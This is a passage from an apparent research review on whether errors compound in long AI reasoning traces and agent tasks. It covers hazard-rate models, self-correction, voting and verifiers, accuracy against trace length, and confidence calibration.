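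A similar curve can arise without any accumulation of errors. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, treats a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, like an opponent's chess rating. In the simplest version, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks succeeds at a task of t hours with probability 1/(1 + t). It completes 33% of two-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 25% and 0.4% if its success rate halved with each additional hour. The reply argues that this model explains the data about as well as the half-life model. Longer tasks would then be harder as a whole, and earlier mistakes need not explain why the agent fails at them more often.

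In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which gives a task of length t a success rate of

exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, which is the opposite of what compounding errors would produce.

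But this pattern could be a selection effect, as Ord warned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every hour of task length for half of the tasks, and with every ten hours for the other half. The agent would complete 41% of four-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would then predict 17% for eight-hour tasks, but the agent would complete 29%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The failure rate would seem to fall with length, although it is constant within every task.

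*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success curves of the kinds fitted to METR's data can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information. If the rate is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task of the same kind once. If the rate rises during a task, the second hour of the longer task is riskier than a repeat of the first hour, so the agent is more likely to complete the short task twice than the long task once.

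In METR's first data release, the five leading models had a higher failure rate per unit of task length on longer tasks. By the median estimate, a model was about as likely to complete a task on both of two attempts as to complete a task 1.3 times as long on one attempt. With a constant failure rate, the longer task would be twice as long. The 95% confidence intervals excluded a constant rate for all five models, even when Zhao compared only attempts from different batches. The evidence in the second release is weaker, because none of its ten leading models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed with people. No model in either release showed clear evidence of a falling rate.

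Compounding errors would produce a rising failure rate, but so would tasks whose difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time people need to do them. Zhao's reading also assumes that a two-hour task begins like a one-hour task. METR's data include no task at two different lengths, so they can't be used to test that assumption. For now, success rates on long tasks do not show whether agents' errors compound.

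### Noticing, locating and repairing an error

Recovery involves at least three abilities: noticing that something is wrong, locating the wrong step and producing a better one. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured these abilities on 500 school mathematics problems with three older models, none of them a reasoning model. The models made 346 errors in total. Li then asked each model whether its wrong solutions were correct, and had it try to repair them in several ways.

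| Model | Wrong solutions | Noticed the error | Repaired after checking | Repaired with a hint | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |

The hint was the model's own guess about which step was wrong. It made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku less successful at repairing solutions, perhaps because a wrong guess directed them to the wrong step. Li states that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat repaired eight solutions with a hint and five without.

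Li also concludes that the most accurate model was the worst at correcting itself, and suggests that strong models make deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the problem. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek-Chat had only 30 errors to repair, and the confidence intervals for the three repair rates overlap. The models also classified their own errors, which is unreliable because they may not understand them.

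Claude 3 Haiku repaired 29% of its wrong solutions but identified only 10% of them as wrong. Solving a problem again can fix an error that the model has not identified, but it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Li tested only wrong solutions, so we can't tell from the repair rates whether checking made the models more accurate overall.

An ordinary trace has no clear boundaries between its steps, which makes errors harder to locate. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes its reasoning as separate thoughts. If the model finds an error, it returns to the thought where the error occurred and tries a different continuation. When the model could use an outside checker to test whether its answer was right, the method improved results by 20–40% over ordinary chains of thought. Without the checker, the method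 still corrected more answers than it spoiled.

### Votes, tests and proof checkers

A model that cannot reliably notice its own errors may do much better with outside help. One way to help is to keep errors out of the record. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would have practically no chance of completing it.

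Their system asked a model for one move at a time and collected several answers to each request. It accepted a move once that move was k votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree, the right answer wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99.9% and the winning move must lead by three votes, a wrong move wins about once in a billion moves, so the whole solution is correct 99.9% of the time. If p is 99%, a lead of three votes makes the whole solution correct only 34% of the time, but a lead of four raises that to 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so keeping very long tasks reliable takes fairly little extra voting per move.

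The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning trace, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The model was wrong in about 0.1% of short answers but about 10% of those longer than roughly 700 tokens. The system completed the puzzle with no errors.

In the two-state model, voting lowers e but doesn't change r. Voting works only if errors are at least partly independent. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. If a model misreads a question in the same way most of the time, voting will select the misreading.

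The task was also unusually easy to divide. Every request included a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so the model never had to find a plan and never saw a long history of its own mistakes. Voting less often is much less effective, because two long attempts rarely agree at every step. In the word-adding task, Sinha and colleagues found that voting on final answers made only a marginal difference to how long a task models could handle.

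Another option is to have the model write a program and test it. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, applied this to American tax returns, in which one wrong entry can affect many others. When GPT-6 filled in returns directly, it got 83% of individual entries right but only 38% of whole returns. When it instead translated the tax forms and instructions into a program that did the calculations, 95% of returns were right. After it revised the program using results from test returns, every return was right in a final evaluation on returns that had not been used for the revisions.

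Most of GPT-6's improvement came from having a program do the arithmetic, not from repairing mistakes. (The percentages suggest that the evaluations with and without a program used slightly different sets of returns.) Repair mattered more for weaker translations. Claude Opus 5.5's first program got 53% of returns right, and testing and revision raised this to 95%. Han and colleagues had also designed a method that identified the wrong entry and rewrote only that part of the program. It reached only 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, so locating errors more precisely did not always produce better repairs.

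Test cases can miss mistakes, but a proof checker for a language such as Lean accepts a proof only if each line follows from what came before, so a million-line proof that passes is as trustworthy as a ten-line one.

A model can therefore make many mistakes while writing a long proof and still end with a correct one. An invalid step can delay the proof, but it cannot remain in the finished version.

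The checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement as written, so people still have to make sure the statement is the one they meant. Han and colleagues raise the same problem for tax law, where a program can run without errors and still encode the wrong rule. Most questions also have no formal statement to check. If a model forecasts that a bridge will open on time because the contractor will add night shifts, Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, but not that the contractor will add the shifts.

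## Whether longer traces are less accurate

Most questions have no proof checker, so people may look for signs of error in the trace itself. Length would be a useful sign if the argument's third premise, that longer traces are less often right, is true.

Longer reasoning traces are often less accurate. Hu and colleagues cite five studies from 2025 in which accuracy rose with trace length, peaked and then fell. They also cite two in which wrong answers tended to follow longer traces than right ones. These findings leave open whether the extra reasoning caused the wrong answers.

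### Accuracy at different lengths

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, gave four reasoning models 150 problems from MATH-500, a standard set of competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. Each model attempted every problem three times. The researchers sorted each model's 450 traces by length into ten equal groups. The table shows seven groups for two of the models.

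| Group | DeepSeek-R1: average words | DeepSeek-R1: accuracy | Qwen3-30B-Thinking: average words | Qwen3-30B-Thinking: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 141 | 80.0% | 483 | 93.3% |
| 2 | 192 | 91.1% | 652 | 100.0% |
| 4 | 322 | 93.3% | 1,674 | 77.8% |
| 6 | 534 | 84.4% | 2,412 | 75.6% |
| 8 | 1,359 | 80.0% | 3,887 | 75.6% |
| 9 | 2,580 | 62.2% | 4,961 | 68.9% |
| 10 (longest) | 4,525 | 44.4% | 8,898 | 84.4% |

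DeepSeek-R1's accuracy drops steeply in the last two groups. A much smaller model trained on R1's traces did even worse, falling from 91.1% in the third group to 24.4% in the tenth. But Qwen3's longest traces were slightly more accurate than its average across the ten groups. Its accuracy still fell by 31 points between the second group and the ninth before recovering, so Zhai and colleagues are generous to call it "essentially flat." Each group has only 45 traces, so some of these swings may be due to chance.

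Zhai and colleagues think that an unusually long trace from R1 means the model is having trouble with the problem, and that Qwen3 writes long traces routinely. To measure this, they cut correct traces short at different points and made the model answer immediately. On average, 91% of the steps in Qwen3's correct MATH-500 traces came after the point where it could first answer correctly, compared with 69% for R1. They also prove, in a simple mathematical model, that a system rewarded only for right answers never gains by stopping early. A trace can therefore be long because the model continued after solving the problem.

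The two models may also differ because responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, and a trace cut off before reaching an answer will usually count as wrong. R1's longest traces averaged about 4,500 words, which could be close to the limit in text full of formulas. Qwen3's longest traces averaged more than 8,192 words, so the limit can't have applied to them in the same way.

In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) found that the accuracy of traces from two small models fell by about 9 percentage points for every additional 512 tokens. Most of that decline came from traces that had hit the length limit. Among traces that ended on their own, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points per 512 tokens for one model and 1.1 for the other, and the smaller figure could be due to chance.

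Accuracy also rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer in tasks outside mathematics. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to read a document, reason briefly and decide whether the document supports a claim. The model was most accurate with medium-length reasoning. It accepted too many unsupported claims after very short reasoning and rejected too many supported ones after very long reasoning. But Rao and colleagues do not attribute these errors to length, because the claims that led to longer reasoning were also harder.

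### What could make long traces look worse

Accuracy may fall as traces get longer because long reasoning causes errors, as the premise requires, but it may also fall because hard problems lead to both long traces and wrong answers. Suppose a model uses about 500 tokens on easy problems and gets 90% of them right, and uses about 3,000 tokens on hard ones and gets 40% right. Its long traces are right less than half as often as its short ones, even if the extra reasoning never turned a right answer into a wrong one.

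A different selection effect arises when researchers track accuracy as the reasoning proceeds. They might pause every unfinished trace at 1,000 tokens and again at 2,000, asking for an answer each time. Many traces on easy problems finish between the two checks, so those left at the second check are mostly on harder problems. Measured accuracy can therefore fall even if no trace changes its answer.

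Comparing several traces on the same problem controls for difficulty. When Wang and colleagues did this, longer responses were still wrong more often. But mistakes can also make traces longer, since a model that has gone wrong may run into contradictions and take longer to finish. To find out whether additional reasoning does harm, researchers need to follow the same traces over time or vary the amount of reasoning themselves.

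### The answer available now and the final answer

Zhou and colleagues followed the same traces over time and compared two probabilities at each point, which they call the commitment and the verdict. The commitment is the probability that the model's answer would be right if it had to stop there, and the verdict is the probability that its final answer will be right if it continues. Stopping improves accuracy exactly when the commitment is higher than the verdict.

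In one example, two traces each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. If the models had to answer now, the first would have a 75% chance of being right and the second a 25% chance. Stopping now would therefore raise the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points for the first trace and lower it by 25 for the second. Developers often train programs to predict whether a trace will end correctly, but such a program would give both traces the same score.

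Watching how the prediction changes does not help either. An accurate forecast of the final answer already accounts for the help or harm expected from further reasoning, so it has no predictable trend. For example, if a forecaster gives a trace a 50% chance of success but expects to lower that to 40% after the next paragraph, the forecast should already be 40%.

The answer a model would give if stopped partway through a trace can become more or less likely to be right as the trace continues. If that answer is 75% likely to be right and the final one is 50% likely, continuing lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points on average. Researchers can estimate this drop by making a model answer at some point in a trace, having it continue from the same point several times, and comparing the accuracy of the early and final answers.

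### Splitting a falling curve

Zhou and colleagues also separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of traces finishing. Let M(T) be the share of unfinished traces whose current answer is right after T tokens. Between an earlier point T and a later point T′, it changes by

M(T′) − M(T) = change within traces + change in which traces remain

The change within traces is how much accuracy changes from T to T′ among the traces still running at T′. The change in which traces remain is the accuracy at T of the traces that will still be running at T′, minus the accuracy at T of all the traces running then.

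In a made-up example, ten traces are running at 1,000 tokens, and seven of them have the right answer. Five of those seven then finish, leaving five traces, two of which already have the right answer. By 2,000 tokens, one more of the five does too.

| | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten traces at 1,000 tokens | 7 | 70% |
| The five that continue, at 1,000 tokens | 2 | 40% |
| The same five at 2,000 tokens | 3 | 60% |

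Accuracy among the traces still running falls from 70% to 60%. Changes within traces raise it by 20 points, while the change in which traces remain lowers it by 30. A graph of accuracy against length would show a decline, even though one answer got better and none got worse.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to six small reasoning models working on the harder problems in MATH-500, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Every 512 tokens, they copied each trace, ended the reasoning in the copy and asked for an answer, while the original continued. The table shows the changes from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, in percentage points rounded to one decimal place.

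| Model | Accuracy of running traces | Change within traces | Change in which traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

Accuracy among the traces still running fell for five of the models. In each case, the remaining traces had improved on average, and the decline came from more accurate traces finishing and leaving the group. The same explanation held for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. For Qwen3.5, accuracy among running traces rose even as some traces finished.

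These totals combine four intervals, and the gains shrank towards the end. In the last 512 tokens, accuracy within traces fell by 0.7 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and rose by 2.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and neither change is clearly different from zero. When the researchers raised the smaller model's limit to 16,384 tokens, its accuracy among traces still running fell by 28.6 points between 4,096 tokens and the new limit. They estimate that accuracy within traces rose by 7.9 points over that range, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 21.8. The decline was therefore mostly a selection effect, but we can't tell whether the additional reasoning was still helping.

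### How often a model loses a right answer

An average improvement can hide some harm. To look for such harm, Zhou and colleagues took every trace in which the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a right answer at a check within the first 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the trace ended, which avoided selecting for failures. They then had the model continue four times from each of these 379 starting points.

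Since every continuation began with a correct answer, accuracy could only stay the same or fall. It fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 5.2. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points, and at least two of the four lost it at 13.

The losses also tended to cluster on particular problems. The researchers ran the model eight more times on each of 367 problems, producing 2,936 traces. In 100 of these, or 3.4%, the model reached a right answer early and finished with a wrong one. Ten problems accounted for 40% of these failures. If every step carried the same risk, the failures would have been spread more evenly across problems.

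Temporary losses of the right answer were more common. In about 11% of the model's original traces on these problems, the answer changed from right to wrong at some point, but most of these traces still ended with the right answer.

The researchers then tried to make the model abandon its right answer. At 90 of the starting points, they inserted a sentence that appeared to correct an earlier error but gave a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32.2% of the time and usually gave the inserted answer. When it continued reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. It ended with the inserted answer in only 5% of cases.

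This is good evidence against the premise that errors stay in a trace and make later steps wrong. It seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that models struggle to recover from the openings of their own failed attempts. But every starting point in the hint experiment came after the model had reached a right answer, so the trace usually contained sound work that the model could check or repeat, while a failed attempt may contain none. A false statement can be easier to reject when it contradicts good reasoning than when the rest of the trace depends on it.

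If models rarely switch from a right answer to a wrong one, stopping them early can't improve accuracy much. Zhou and colleagues calculated the benefit of a perfect rule, which uses the right answers to stop each trace at the best check. It would have raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80% for the 7-billion-parameter one. With about 100 test traces per model, each gain amounts to two more right answers. The perfect rule would also have used 39% fewer tokens, so early stopping could still save money.

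Practical rules did worse because they also stopped traces that were about to improve. For example, stopping the smaller model when two checks in a row gave the same answer lowered its accuracy to 65.5%. None of the 44 practical versions tested on this model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

All these results come from mathematics and from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and many of the traces hit a token limit. A further test used 30 harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with four traces per problem. Only 12 of the 120 traces had a right answer early enough to count, and none of those ended with a wrong one. With so few traces, that result is compatible with a true rate of switching from right to wrong of up to about 25%.

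The rates also depend on how researchers measure them. In a set of 240 traces, checking every 256 tokens instead of every 512 raised the number with a lost answer from five to seven. When the researchers ended the reasoning without explicitly asking for an answer, the model usually kept reasoning. The "answer available now" is therefore partly a product of the method, although the final accuracy of the continuations does not depend on the method in the same way.

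### When a larger budget lowers accuracy

If researchers give the same model the same questions and change only the reasoning budget, selection cannot explain a fall in accuracy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as the budget grows. In the simplest task, a model reads that someone has two items, such as an apple and an orange, followed by up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities. It must then say how many fruits the person has, and the answer is always two.

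Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right without a reasoning trace, but only 85–90% right when it reasoned at length. When the irrelevant material was computer code, the model's accuracy fell to about 80%. In the traces, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details, apparently trying to use everything in the question.

OpenAI's o3 was less affected by these distractions, and its accuracy rose with more reasoning when the question contained code. But it had trouble with trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often applied the complicated solution to the birthday paradox, although the answer was one. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate on these questions, perhaps because the additions hid the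 resemblance to the puzzles.

Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study time when it answered without a trace, but as its reasoning budget grew, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. This is close to what happens with detailed scenarios, because sleep and stress are plausible causes of a poor grade, and a longer trace has room to consider more such causes. The problem largely disappeared when the model was first shown 8 or 16 other students with their grades.

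Gema and colleagues also had models answer each question five times without a set budget, then compared the shorter responses with the longer ones. When the counting task included five irrelevant statements, 70% of DeepSeek-R1's shortest responses were correct, but only 30% of its longest were. Its accuracy did not fall like this when the researchers set the budget. On logic puzzles, which require models to combine many clues, accuracy also fell more consistently with length when there was no set budget.

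Part of that decline probably comes from mistakes that made the responses longer. The comparison is not decisive, because models followed the set budgets only loosely, which would weaken any effect of the budget. The instructions also used phrases such as "think harder", which may have affected accuracy separately from length by making a trivial question look like a trick.

The researchers designed most of these tasks to make reasoning fail, as Tversky and Kahneman designed theirs to produce errors. On several standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as the models reasoned longer. The results show that more reasoning can lower accuracy on the same questions, particularly simple ones with misleading material, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

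Larger reasoning budgets usually improve accuracy on harder tasks. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found that they made models more accurate on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests how well AI agents forecast world events, compared five effort settings for GPT-5.5, a newer model than any in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Accuracy rose with effort up to the "high" setting but did not improve further at "xhigh", the setting above it. The model also made many more tool calls at high effort, so some of the gain may have come from better information rather than longer reasoning.

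### Random and systematic errors

When a model gets a question wrong after long reasoning, it may make the same mistake on every run or different ones. Hägele and colleagues measured this by having models answer each question at least 30 times. They divided the total error into a systematic part, the error of the model's average answer, and a random part, caused by variation around that average.

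The table shows how this works on an invented question with four options, where A is right and the model answers 12 times. It uses squared error, one of the study's three measures, which all gave similar results. Each wrong answer has an error of 2, because it is off by 1 on the option the model chose and by 1 on A.

| Answers | Average error | Systematic part | Random part | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
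| B 12 times | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 6 times, B 6 times | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A 6 times, B, C and D twice each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |

The last two rows have the same accuracy, but the errors in the last row are more scattered. They are also easier to correct, since A would win a vote there, while A and B would tie in the row above.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on science questions, software tasks and other problems. A larger share of the models' error was random on questions that led to longer reasoning. Some of this could be because those questions were harder, so they also compared longer and shorter responses to the same question. The longer responses still had a larger share of random error, but they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

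That result counts against the third premise, at least for these models, because accuracy barely fell with length among traces answering the same question. Wang and colleagues did find a drop with smaller models on mathematics problems, so the relationship may depend on the model and the task.

Unlike a response that happened to run long, a larger budget setting slightly reduced the random share for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that larger budgets allow more checking and backtracking, but this is a guess because developers do not publish how the settings work.

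Averaging several answers reduces random error. With o4-mini, the random part of the error shrank in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while the systematic part stayed the same. A user can therefore detect many errors that follow long reasoning by asking again and checking whether the answer changes. Asking more people the Linda problem wouldn't reveal the mistake, because most people make the same one. Some errors after long reasoning are probably systematic too. Claude Opus 4's shift towards sleep and stress appeared across 500 students, so running the model again would probably have reproduced it.

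## How reasoning changes a model's confidence on questions with known answers

If a model makes the same mistake on every run, asking again will not reveal it, but low confidence might. The argument's fourth premise is that long reasoning removes this warning, because each plausible step raises confidence in the answer. Researchers can test this premise on questions with known answers by comparing a model's confidence with how often it is right.

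### Three measures of confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three ways, which can give very different results. In an invented example, a model answers the question about 66666 ten times. Seven of its traces end with the answer 19 bits and three with 20 bits.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Result for a run that ends in "19 bits" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be right | 85% |
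| Token probability | Read off the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer | 99% |
| Agreement | Count how many of the ten runs gave the same answer | 70% |

The token probability is so high because the trace has already reached a conclusion and the model only has to repeat it. After a trace that concluded 20, the model would give "20 bits" the same 99%. To find the probability of "19 bits" before the model has written any particular trace, we have to average over all the traces it might write:

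P(answer given question) = sum over traces of P(trace given question) × P(answer given question and trace)

If the traces that concluded 20 give "19 bits" a 1% chance, its average probability across all traces is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. Agreement between runs estimates this average, while the token probability from one run describes only that run's trace, so the 99% and the 70% are consistent. Either figure can differ from the chance that the answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake on every run.

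Researchers also use different measures to judge the resulting confidence figures. Calibration error and the Brier score compare confidence with actual results. Other measures assess only how confidence ranks the answers. A common one is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random confidence figures and 1 for a perfect ranking. A model that gives 95% confidence to all its right answers and 90% to all its wrong ones has a perfect AUROC, although it is badly overconfident about the wrong ones.

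### Stated confidence in reasoning models

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base. One pair was a single model, Qwen3, with its reasoning switched on and off. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of short factual questions and four of harder multiple-choice questions. For every answer, the model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%).

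In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration and ranking. The table shows three of the pairs on NonambigQA, one of the factual sets, with the ordinary model first.

| Pair | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | 51.7% and 49.1% | 0.297 and 0.195 | 0.303 and 0.241 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 64.0% and 57.0% | 0.246 and 0.209 | 0.269 and 0.251 |
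| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep | 51.1% and 45.2% | 0.302 and 0.288 | 0.302 and 0.289 |

In all three pairs, the reasoning model got fewer questions right but was better calibrated, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement in calibration. The ordinary models tended to choose the highest confidence levels whatever the question. Qwen2.5 chose one of the top two levels for more than 80% of the questions in TriviaQA, the other factual set. R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale, although it rarely reported confidence below 50%.

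The count of 33 is slightly too high. On one set of mathematics questions, R1-Distill-Qwen had a higher calibration error than Qwen2.5 (0.105 against 0.094), but Yoon and colleagues do not include this among the three exceptions they report. Their main results also show identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 on every set, which looks like a copying error.

The format in which models give their confidence matters more. When models wrote their own probability instead of choosing a confidence level, three of the four reasoning models tested this way had a higher calibration error on NonambigQA than their non-reasoning counterparts. Two of those differences were tiny, but GLM-Z1's error was 0.306, compared with 0.217 for GLM-4. All four reasoning models were still better than their counterparts at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

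A newer study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), included larger commercial models. It tested five reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and six others on six sets of questions. Across all the sets, the models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%.

In LifeEval, one of the sets, a model receives a person's sex and current age and guesses the person's age at death. The model then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the true probability for each guess, so the researchers could check each stated probability separately.

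| Models | Average confidence | Average true probability | Calibration error | Correlation of confidence with true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.94 |
| Six other models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.48 |

The two groups' guesses were almost equally accurate, but the reasoning models' confidence matched their accuracy much better. Their traces may not be the only reason. The researchers told every model to reason step by step, and the other group included some older and much smaller models. Some of the models may also have learned the life tables during training.

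Michael and colleagues found that models, like people, are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When a guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, compared with 80.5% and 92.0% when it only had to be within 20 years. Hard questions also lead to longer reasoning, so length and overconfidence can be correlated even if longer reasoning doesn't cause overconfidence. The hard-easy pattern was much weaker in the reasoning models.

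### How confidence changes during a trace

Yoon and colleagues stopped traces partway through to see whether each step raises confidence. One question was which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill-Qwen would have given the right answer, Cleisthenes, wherever they stopped it. But its confidence rose when the trace identified Cleisthenes as the council's creator, fell when Pericles came up as a possibility, and rose again when the trace ruled him out.

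They then cut the traces on the factual questions at every tenth of their length and had the model answer and state its confidence at each cut. The accuracy of the answers changed little, but the reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate on almost every measure. The ordinary models' confidence did not improve in this way over their chains of thought, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before any reasoning.

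The researchers also removed different kinds of text from R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and had it answer again. Another model, GPT-4.1, did the more complicated editing.

| Trace | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: calibration error | NonambigQA: accuracy | NonambigQA: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 49.4% | 0.187 |
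| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 50.0% | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 50.0% | 0.341 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 45.7% | 0.359 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking from the trace hurt calibration the most. It left a one-sided case for the model's answer, and the model's calibration error was about the same as with no trace. Similarly, people who wrote only a supporting reason were no better calibrated than before.

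The one-sided traces were also shorter, and in the example Yoon and colleagues print, the editing also removed the expressions of doubt. Neither difference seems to explain the whole result. Removing only the expressions of doubt raised the calibration error less than the one-sided editing did. It also improved the ranking on TriviaQA, because the model then almost always chose 95% or 65%, and its answers at 95% were generally right.

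The researchers also made the reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their traces, but this did not reliably improve calibration. Three ordinary models, however, became better calibrated on both factual sets after seeing only three examples of a reasoning model's traces. GLM-4's calibration error on NonambigQA, for example, fell from 0.338 to 0.126. How the models used the extra text apparently mattered more than its length.

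Longer reasoning can also make a model less confident. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks with many right answers, such as listing every possible timetable for a set of courses, and compared a model's confidence with the share of all solutions it had found. Models that reasoned only briefly had calibration errors above 0.78. Reasoning models were better calibrated, and longer traces came with lower confidence.

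That correlation could arise because harder problems produce longer traces, but the researchers also stopped traces after different numbers of rounds of reflection. With more rounds, models found more solutions and stated lower confidence, and both changes reduced overconfidence. The calibration errors of the two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, still stayed above 0.56.

Such large errors may be partly due to how the models interpreted the question. When asked to list sets of numbers with a given sum, Qwen3-8B found only 21% of the solutions, but 86% of the sets it listed were valid. High confidence would have been reasonable if it interpreted the question as being about whether the sets it listed were valid.

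### When the trace contains the answer

The evidence best supports the premise when confidence is measured by token probabilities. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. It measured how well confidence ranked the answers, using a score based on how quickly the error rate falls as the least confident answers are discarded. A random order scores 0, and a perfect order scores 1. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B when it answered directly and when it reasoned first.

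| Questions | Token probability | Self-assessment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 0.71 and 0.23 | 0.71 and 0.31 | 0.53 and 0.26 |
| General knowledge about images | 0.53 and 0.24 | 0.47 and 0.44 | 0.44 and 0.48 |
| Expert-level exam questions | 0.45 and 0.12 | 0.38 and 0.41 | 0.11 and 0.43 |
| Mathematics with images | 0.43 and 0.22 | 0.47 and 0.56 | 0.35 and 0.68 |

Reasoning made token probabilities much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on all four sets, including the two where it improved accuracy. Agreement became better at separating them on three sets, and improved most on the two where accuracy rose.

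The results for self-assessment, a measure similar to stated confidence, were mixed. The researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". Self-assessment was worse at ranking answers on all four sets in a version of the model trained to reason than in the ordinary version without a trace. This is harder to reconcile with the results of Yoon and colleagues, although the two studies used different models, questions and ways of asking.

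Welch and colleagues think token probabilities rise because the trace commits the model to an answer before the model writes it down. They tested this by replacing every mention of the final answer with a blank marker in about 3,900 traces. The ranking score for token probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model achieved without a trace. Blanking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The results were less clear on mathematics, where blanking random tokens did a lot of harm, probably because it removed parts of the working.

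The model assigned a higher token probability to answers that its trace mentioned more often, even when they were wrong. Longer traces were associated with lower confidence on all three measures. So repeating a conclusion makes the model more likely to write it again, but length by itself does not.

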